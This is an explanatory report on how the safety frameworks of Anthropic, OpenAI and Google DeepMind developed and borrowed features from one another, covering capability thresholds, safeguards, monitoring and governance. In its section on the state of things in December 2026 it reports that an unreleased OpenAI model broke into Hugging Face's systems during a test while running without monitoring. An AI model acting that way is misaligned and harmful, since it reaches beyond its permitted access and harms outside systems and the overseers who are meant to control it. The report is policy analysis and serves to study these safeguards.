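# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Borrowed Design Features for Their AI Safety Frameworks

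## The three safety frameworks and their versions

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer describes the dangerous capabilities its models might have, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, how it tests for them, and what safeguards and decisions will follow if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

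All three frameworks cover only very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set the threshold at "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. The companies address other harms in separate documents, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy and Google's AI Principles.

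### Why developers began publishing them in 2023

Anthropic published the first of the three frameworks on 19 September 2023. Its central commitment, restated in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. A conditional promise suits this technology because developers cannot tell exactly what a larger model will be able to do until they have trained it. They can avoid unnecessary safeguards on today's model and add stronger ones if the next model needs them. OpenAI published its framework three months later, with the stated aim of developing the science of catastrophic risk "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary".

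Publishing a safety framework also helps the company internally. Anthropic counts the RSP's role as a "forcing function" among the policy's successes. By this it means that a public goal gets work done that needs several teams at once and might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

Anthropic also hoped rivals would imitate its framework. In October 2024 it wrote that its goal since the first release had been to offer "an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives a fuller account. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies can adopt safety techniques that others have published, and good practices attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much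 more interested in that practice. Both accounts come from Anthropic and describe 2023 in retrospect. They are good evidence that the company hoped for imitation, but very little evidence that it occurred.

### What a framework contains

The documents differ in layout, but each has the same five working parts.

All three current frameworks list biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research as risk areas. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks. The main table of Anthropic's current RSP has no such threshold, but it does have an entry for misaligned AI systems (those that might pursue goals their developer never intended) in high-stakes settings.

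In each area, the developer describes one or more **capability thresholds**, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One Anthropic threshold covers AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI calls its two thresholds High and Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

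Developers run tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do. OpenAI combines automated tests, which it can repeat often, with slower "deep dives" by experts. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its early evaluations had lacked basic techniques for this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

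**Safeguards** fall broadly into two groups. Some aim to prevent users from misusing the model: classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), access controls, and bounties for people who find ways around the protections. Others protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft, because a thief could run the model without screening. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for a graded set of these safeguards. Its 2023 policy also applied the term to models.

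The last part is a **decision procedure**, which names the people who read the evidence and choose whether to go ahead.

### The versions in order

By early December 2026 the three companies had published fifteen versions between them.

| Date | Anthropic: RSP | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | | |
| 18 December 2023 | | Beta | |
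| 17 May 2024 | | | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | | |
| 4 February 2025 | | | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | | |
| 15 April 2025 | | 2 | |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | | |
| 22 September 2025 | | | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | | |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | | |
| 17 April 2026 | | | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | | |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | | |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | | |

The Anthropic dates come from the changelog at the back of the RSP, and the months match those in *Published company policies*, an independent index by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Google DeepMind keeps its own dated list. The exact day for OpenAI's beta comes from AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents. Anthropic gives the day each version took effect, and under its current rules it may publish the text earlier. A few days could matter in deciding which company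 introduced a feature first, since Anthropic and OpenAI released versions about two weeks apart in the spring of 2025.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. RSP 2.2 only amended a footnote, to exclude certain kinds of insider from the thieves that one security standard must stop. RSP 2.0 was a large revision that followed a review of Anthropic's compliance with its own rules. Anthropic found small breaches, including a round of evaluations finished three days late, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

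RSP 3.0 was an even larger revision. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a response to what the company had learned over two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In it, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. The four revisions since then have been narrower. For instance, Anthropic has twice reworded its threshold for automated research, and it now shares its fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff.

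OpenAI has revised its framework only once, but thoroughly. The beta had four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and version 2 keeps only the top two. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* regrets this cut, arguing that the lower levels had helped people think about what different models can do. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts six changes in Google DeepMind's latest edition, version 3.1, three of them editorial.

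### How each document works and who decides

The current RSP has four parts. The first is a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, the third sets rules for the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and the fourth covers governance.

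The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Both must explicitly approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the RSP, in consultation with the Trust. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, who publish their opinion but have no veto.

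OpenAI built version 2 around categories of capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI has mature tests and binding thresholds, from Research Categories, which it is still studying. Capabilities reports and safeguards reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders from across the company, which can recommend deployment, further testing or stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

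Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is 20 pages long and organized by domain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for machine-learning research and misalignment. It defines five CCLs, as well as two lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for significant but less than severe harm. Its five-stage process starts with identifying a risk and ends with a decision about it.

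In version 2.0 of its framework, Google assigned approval of the response to a model that triggers a warning to several internal councils, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Safety Compliance Council. Version 3.1 describes internal governance more fully. According to a report in the Russian technology press, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), Google planned to move about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks out of DeepMind and into its public policy and government relations division, starting in September 2026.

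At all three companies, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it, and most of the checks on them come from that company's own board.

The table above leaves out some related documents that are easy to confuse with the frameworks. Anthropic addresses legal requirements, such as those in California's AI safety law SB 53, in separate compliance documents to keep the RSP focused on the risks the company ranks highest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate from the Preparedness Framework and has its own risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

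### Where the frameworks stand in December 2026

Google DeepMind's version 3.1 was still the newest version the company listed when Rijo wrote about it on 23 September 2026, and no later one appears to have come out since.

Anthropic has not revised the RSP since July, and its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security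 measures can keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

In its October roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). This could be a new edition of the RSP, or it could be a proposal for lawmakers.

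Of the three companies, only OpenAI has announced a rewrite of its framework. Two events in the summer of 2026 led to it. First, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. Version 2 of the framework requires sufficient safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it.

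On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It had already paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next, and it was holding back its largest planned run. It had also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that the model that broke into Hugging Face had run without such monitoring because the company underestimated it.

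Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) uses a stronger word than "evolve", describing OpenAI as "in the process of rewriting" a document that mostly dates back to 2023. The Critical threshold does date back to the 2023 beta, but the version in force is from April 2025.

OpenAI was still using version 2 in early December and had not yet published the new version. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it used version 2 to designate Astra as its first model at the Critical level. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes OpenAI's current safeguards at each stage, from sealed-off research environments to protections against misuse after release, but does not replace the framework.

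## What counts as borrowing and how it can be shown

When two safety frameworks share a feature, one company may have copied the other. The companies may also have used the same outside document, found the same answer separately, or responded to the same law or public pledge. Political scientists face the same problem when different governments adopt similar policies. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) reviews the possible causes and repeats Colin Bennett's warning that similar policies in two countries do not by themselves show that either country influenced the other.

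### Four explanations for a shared feature

**Direct borrowing** means that one developer takes a feature from another's framework. OpenAI acknowledged a partial case in April 2025, when it set five criteria for deciding which risks to track and said that Meta's framework had informed them. A borrower may change what it takes. A developer may also be influenced by a rival's rule that it studies and rejects, but outsiders can't detect this by looking for similarities between the frameworks.

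Developers have a **common source** when two or more of them take the same feature from a document that none of them wrote. A report by RAND, an American research institute, set out a scale of security levels for protecting model weights. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* matched the company's own security levels to RAND's. Anthropic later used the top of the same scale to explain why it could not meet its most demanding security goals alone. Either company could have found RAND's report without the other's framework.

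**Independent convergence** happens when developers reach the same feature separately because they face the same problem. Holzinger and Knill compare it to people opening their umbrellas in a rainstorm. Any company that fears the theft of a dangerous model has reason to guard the weights, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds such measures in eleven of twelve companies' policies. Strictly speaking, this explanation requires that the companies not know of each other's choices, which is hard to believe of rivals once the first framework was public. It is more useful to ask whether the later company would have adopted the feature without the earlier example.

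A **parallel response** occurs when developers adopt a feature because the same law or public pledge calls for it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the deadline as the Paris summit in February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least twelve companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The pledge is a good explanation for many of those later frameworks but a poor one for the first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which METR (2024) lists as already published when the companies signed. Google DeepMind's came out the same month as the summit, though, so the company may have written it with the pledge in mind.

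A feature can have more than one of these origins. Google DeepMind (2024) said its first framework both built on its own research into testing for critical capabilities and followed an "emerging approach" in the field.

Laws also make borrowing harder to identify, because developers influence them. Anthropic believes the principles behind its RSP and similar policies helped inform California's SB 53 and other AI rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation. A company that adds a feature to comply with SB 53 may therefore be adopting a rival's idea indirectly. Holzinger and Knill describe the same pattern among governments. Those that move first often promote their own policy as the international standard to avoid adjusting to someone else's.

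### The evidence that separates them

Dates can rule out borrowing from a later text, but they cannot show that borrowing took place. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that its RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and gave as evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI also puts Anthropic first, with eleven companies after it. But the order could have been the same if all of them had been following the evaluators at METR, then called ARC Evals. METR says it introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic at the time credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" a broader framework that had inspired its own.

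It also matters how distinctive the shared wording or structure is. *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously* (Braun and Gilardi, 2006) uses "spurious diffusion" for a policy that seems to spread between governments that in fact chose it independently. The paper points out that this explanation assumes the problem has a natural, rational solution. If it has none, many separate actors are unlikely to choose the same policy. It therefore helps to ask how many other reasonable choices the later developer had.

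Matching numbers are useful evidence of borrowing because the choice of number is often somewhat arbitrary. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. Naver, a South Korean internet company, later set a goal of testing every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Other numbers would have worked just as well, and Anthropic's policy in 2025 used a factor of four and a period of six months. Naver's match with Google DeepMind is fairly strong evidence of a link, even without an acknowledgement.

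**Opportunity** is usually weak evidence of borrowing, because anyone can read a published framework. It is most useful for ruling out borrowing from a rival's text, when a developer had the feature before that text came out. Occasionally there is proof that a developer had a particular document. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework links to the file of Anthropic's RSP 2.1, which had taken effect fifteen days earlier. The link does not show when OpenAI's staff first read the policy or whether the policy changed their draft.

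An **acknowledgement** is usually the best evidence available, but its exact wording matters. Anthropic says that ARC Evals' framework "inspired our approach", which is a statement of influence. OpenAI says that its capabilities and safeguards reports "parallel" Anthropic's, which establishes only a similarity. Google DeepMind cites sources for its framework as a whole. The first version cites the UK government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI together in one footnote, and its closing note thanks METR for its expertise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to the footnote. These citations show that the company knew its rivals' work but not which features, if any, it took from each. OpenAI's thanks to unnamed "industry peers" are vaguer still. A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence against borrowing, because companies, unlike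 scholars, have no duty to cite the sources of their policies.

Finally, an **outside document** may offer the same feature. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommends that a policy cover five things:

- the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe;
- the protections needed to contain the risks;
- tests that give early warning;
- a plan for responding, including a pause if necessary;
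- ways to hold the company accountable.

A developer that had read only this list could have written a framework with the same basic parts as Anthropic's. Similarities can now also come from legal texts. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess capability thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define tiers of risk by capability. A threshold in a new framework is therefore little evidence of copying, though unusual wording could still be evidence of it.

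Shared sources can also make a feature's popularity weaker evidence of its merit. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compares. If most of those companies had read the same few documents, the count does not represent nine separate judgments that thresholds are a good idea. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, which arises when cases that influence one another are treated as independent observations.

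### A calculation with invented numbers

The value of a match depends on how much likelier it is with copying than without. Suppose a reader wants to know whether the people who drafted one framework worked from an earlier one by a rival. Before comparing the texts, the reader puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. "Without copying" here takes in all three of the other explanations. The reader can update the estimate with Bayes' rule:

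odds after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of the match with copying ÷ chance of the match without copying)

OpenAI called its beta framework a "living document" in December 2023, and Anthropic used the same phrase for the RSP in February 2026. It is a stock phrase for any policy that its drafters expect to revise. Suppose that 60% of drafters who worked from the earlier text would use it, and 50% of those who did not.

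Anthropic and OpenAI both require one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the reports have nearly identical names. Many drafters who worked from a rival's text would still choose their own names, so we might assume that copying would produce this match only 30% of the time. A drafter who didn't copy could have required one combined report, or three, or used different names, so we might assume a 1% chance of this match without copying.

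All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Shared feature | Chance of a match with copying | Chance without copying | Ratio | Estimate that copying took place, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Living document" | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Pair of report names | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| Pair of report names, if a widely read outside guide had recommended similar ones | 30% | 15% | 2 | 33% |

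In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of frameworks, 200 involve copying and 800 do not. "Living document" would appear in both texts in 120 of the pairs with copying and 400 of those without. Pairs with copying would therefore make up only 23% of the 520 matches, barely more than the reader's starting estimate of 20%. The report names would match in 60 of the pairs with copying and 8 of those without, so pairs with copying would make up 88% of those 68 matches.

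The report names are much stronger evidence than "living document" because they would so rarely match by chance, even though copying produces that match only half as often. The last row of the table shows why it matters to look for outside documents before drawing a conclusion. In this example, a single guide that recommended similar names would lower the estimate from 88% to 33%.

One way to overstate such a result is to count the two report names as separate pieces of evidence and multiply by the ratio twice. A company that already has a "capabilities report" is quite likely to call the companion document a "safeguards report", so the pair should count once.

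The other mistake is to forget how the match was found. Someone who searches two long documents for similarities will probably find a few that are accidental. If 100 independent features each have a 1% chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one match is about 63%. A reader who finds one striking match after a long search should therefore trust it less than the ratio of 30 suggests.

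### What published texts cannot settle

Outsiders see only the finished frameworks, but companies can share ideas well before they publish. When METR published its recommendations in September 2023, it had already been consulting with "several parties" about such policies. It did not name these parties, any of which could have known the main ideas before Anthropic's policy came out. Companies can also exchange views through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose feedback OpenAI says it may use when it assesses risks. If an idea comes up in a private meeting, the company that publishes it first may not be the one that thought of it.

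People also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of its proposal. If a former employee helps write a similar rule at a new company, the new rule may neither cite the original nor share its wording, and an outsider could easily think the two companies developed their rules independently.

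Publication dates can give the wrong impression of who borrowed from whom. Anthropic's announcement of its RSP credits METR's team with the idea, but METR's recommendations are dated 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the RSP. The phrase "responsible scaling" was also in wider use by the time METR's recommendations came out. METR points to discussions of it in a California state senator's press release and a speech by the UK's technology secretary.

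OpenAI's dates also do not settle whether it had begun its framework before seeing Anthropic's. OpenAI (2023) described work on a Preparedness Framework on 26 October, nearly two months before the beta came out, in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The update came five weeks after Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI presented it as progress on voluntary commitments from July, two months before that policy appeared.

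## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

In all three frameworks, the developer commits to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing, or in some cases further developing, a model with a specified dangerous capability.

In its September 2023 proposal, METR (then ARC Evals) illustrated the idea with biological weapons. Suppose a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that now takes expertise. The developer would need to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help, for example through monitoring and very reliable refusals. It would also need to stop thieves from taking the model's weights and running the model without those restrictions. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model, even from internal use. If its security was too weak, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop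 developing further models with the same ability until its security improved.

The frameworks tie some safeguards to deployment and others to development because misuse and theft become possible at different times. Refusals and monitoring matter once people use a model, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist.

METR hoped that the conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could expect development to stop if dangerous abilities appeared and to continue if they did not. As METR acknowledged, this works only if the tests are accurate. Some readers worried that people would treat such policies as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. A month later, METR revised its text to clarify that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation.

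### The collaboration behind the first version

METR's staff worked on Anthropic's RSP as well as on their own proposal. In the RSP, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and said its commitments were in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that ARC Evals helped Anthropic write version 1.0 of the RSP. Christiano and ARC Evals also advised Anthropic on its tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources without human help. METR credits Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with the framing and language of its own proposal.

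Anthropic therefore got the conditional commitment through direct collaboration, and never presented it as its own invention. It turned the outline into rules that bound a company. It promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) argued that the rule would also create an incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow further scaling.

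### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind took it up

OpenAI knew about responsible scaling policies before it published its own framework. In its October 2023 update for the UK summit, it said it had chosen a different name because capabilities can rise dramatically without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. The difference was mostly in vocabulary, since Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements and METR used the word just as broadly.

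The update also describes an older arrangement in which a joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model the board reviewed, so OpenAI was apparently using a capability threshold before METR or Anthropic published anything about such thresholds. However, crossing the threshold led to a review, not to a set of required safeguards, and the board did not decide whether to train a model.

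In the beta framework, OpenAI recognized other organizations for "contributing to action in this space too", for example by publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and encouraged others in the industry "to adopt similar approaches". OpenAI was grouping its framework with Anthropic's, but it did not say it had taken anything from Anthropic.

The beta's wording is better evidence of borrowing. Anthropic had divided risks into two kinds, with deployment measures for those that arise from "active use" of a model and containment measures for those that arise from "merely possessing" it. Three months later, in the beta text archived by AGORA, OpenAI planned "deployment mitigations" for risks from "active use" and "containment measures" for risks "related to possession of a frontier model".

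METR's proposal also separates theft from misuse, as any developer might, but it does not use this pair of names or define them this way. OpenAI's drafters had therefore probably seen either Anthropic's policy or an unpublished text that both companies used. The overall structure is weaker evidence. FAS finds the beta structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline, so OpenAI could have taken the structure from that outline or from Anthropic's policy.

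Google DeepMind described version 1.0 of its framework as informed by the "broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", the UK government's term for such policies. A footnote to that phrase cites METR and the company's rivals. This is good evidence that Google DeepMind did not come up with the conditional commitment independently, but it does not identify a single source.

Google DeepMind also left half of the commitment unfinished in 2024. It described its thresholds and two scales of safeguards, but put off deciding which safeguards each threshold would require. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests.

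### One biological-weapons threshold in three frameworks

Each company has a threshold for models that help people without specialist training to make a biological weapon. The wording has changed several times.

| Date | Framework | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | Not specified, though Anthropic expected non-state attackers to benefit first | Cause catastrophic harm deliberately; the model would "substantially increase the risk" |
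| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta (High) | "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | Create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, 1.0 | A non-expert | Develop "known biothreats" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 (High) | Novices with "a basic relevant technical background" | Create "known biological or chemical threats" |
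| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, 3.0 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

If these similarities come from borrowing, the companies borrowed in more than one direction. OpenAI was the first of the three to define the threshold by the user's education, and gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example. Ten months later Anthropic did the same, with undergraduate science degrees as its example. OpenAI then replaced its phrase "basic training" with one very close to Anthropic's.

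Shared advice or a private discussion could also have produced the same phrases. METR had already described the underlying worry, that models would make expertise widely available, in 2023. Anthropic said that it drew on commissioned research, outside experts and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum when it chose its capabilities.

The companies also chose similar baselines. In 2023 Anthropic measured the increase in risk against search engines and textbooks, and OpenAI used the same two examples to define its Low level. OpenAI now compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model with the previous one might find only small increases and never reach the threshold, however large the total increase became.

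The three frameworks call for broadly similar safeguards once a model crosses the threshold. Under RSP 2.0, the model needed both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, against misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, against theft by most non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not meet these standards immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires security controls that meet its High standard and, before external deployment, misuse safeguards that meet the same standard. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework recommended the second of its security levels and required an internal body to approve the case for the model's safety before external deployment.

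### Three ways of grading danger

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2, Anthropic's newest model at the time. A model reached ASL-3, and needed all of that level's safeguards, if it either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities.

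Anthropic itself pointed out a limit to the comparison with biosafety. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, but the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". In 2023 it defined only the levels up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI's beta framework graded each risk area separately as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and gave each model two scores per area, one before safeguards and one after. If a model scored High for biological weapons before safeguards, for example, OpenAI would have to strengthen its security to prevent theft of the model. If safeguards brought the score down to Medium, OpenAI could release the model. If the score stayed at High, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. If a model remained at Critical, OpenAI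 could develop it further only to make it safer.

OpenAI could use any safeguards that lowered the score enough, whereas under Anthropic's approach a higher level brought a list of required measures. The weakness of a system like OpenAI's is that much depends on where the levels are set. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a December 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the beta as a responsible scaling policy under another name. An update the next day said that the thresholds for High and Critical looked "way too high", since a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any area.

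OpenAI has since made the Critical threshold for biology harder to reach. In the beta, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. Version 2 drops that criterion but keeps the beta's other two, under which a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or carry out the whole production process without human intervention. The objection to the beta therefore applies at least as strongly to version 2.

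Google DeepMind set thresholds for individual capabilities rather than grading models overall. Version 1.0 of its framework had seven Critical Capability Levels in four risk areas, with names such as "Bio amateur enablement level 1". The numbering left room for higher levels, but only machine-learning research had a level 2. The framework rated safeguards on separate scales, from 0 to 4 for security and from 0 to 3 for deployment. In principle, Google DeepMind could require very strong security for a capability but only moderate restrictions on its use.

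### How the systems grew alike

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped applying ASLs to models and introduced separate capability thresholds to determine when a model needed stronger safeguards. In a 2023 document, it had noted that an ASL was meant "primarily" to refer to safety measures, but had also defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 as kinds of model.

The change allowed a threshold to require stronger security without stronger deployment safeguards, or the reverse. For example, a model that could automate AI research needed at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, but did not automatically need the Deployment Standard. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each new level in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

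Both revisions brought Anthropic closer to its rivals. OpenAI had graded risk areas separately since December 2023, and Google DeepMind had separated security from deployment levels in May 2024. Anthropic credited neither company and said it made the changes because safeguards should target specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in the beta, noting that models do not necessarily improve at the same rate in every area. Any developer that tests models in several areas is likely to notice this, so independent convergence is a good explanation.

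OpenAI changed its own system in April 2025. It removed Low and Medium because they had played no operational part in its work, and gave each remaining level a distinct duty:

- **High** means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and appropriate security during development.
- **Critical** means that a model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards already during development.

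Google DeepMind later moved the other way on lower levels, adding its Tracked Capability Levels beneath the CCLs in April 2026.

OpenAI also stopped scoring models a second time after applying safeguards. It now tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, decides whether it crosses a threshold, and then judges the safeguards separately. Anthropic had tied ASL-3 to a model's underlying knowledge and abilities since 2023, even if safety training kept the model from revealing them. Direct influence is more plausible here, since version 2 of OpenAI's framework cites Anthropic's RSP for the separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. But OpenAI does not say that it took the new order of assessment from Anthropic, and it had practical reasons of its own, such as making clear that a developer can usually reduce risk without making a model less capable.

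Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update.

### From required measures to arguments

Anthropic began to move away from detailed lists of safeguards in 2024. The first RSP had required the company to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, and had suggested fixing a dangerous vulnerability within half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it. RSP 2.0 replaced most such details with results that Anthropic had to demonstrate, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in risk.

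RSP 3.0 included an appendix on ASLs. In the appendix's current version, Anthropic explains that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. For the biological-weapons threshold, the developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

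Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise it. Its own, firmer plan for this threshold is to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. Anthropic therefore still uses the term ASL for safeguards already in place, but ASLs no longer set the requirements for future models.

The new approach lets a developer use better safeguards as researchers invent them. It also makes compliance harder to check, because people are more likely to disagree about whether an argument is strong than about whether a company keeps its logs for 30 days. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge these arguments.

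Google DeepMind had already made a similar change by version 3.0, in September 2025, replacing its numbered deployment levels with a process for developing, testing and reviewing safeguards. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards in version 2 but says they are not a definitive checklist. None of the three companies now relies mainly on a fixed list of measures, but all still describe dangerous abilities in advance, treat misuse and theft as separate problems, and require a judgment that the safeguards are good enough.

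The three companies differ more over when development must stop. OpenAI requires a halt when a model reaches its Critical threshold. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework required deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release, and let the company accept less than the recommended security in some circumstances, such as when comparable models had weaker protection. Anthropic began with the broadest promise to pause, but now commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in others.

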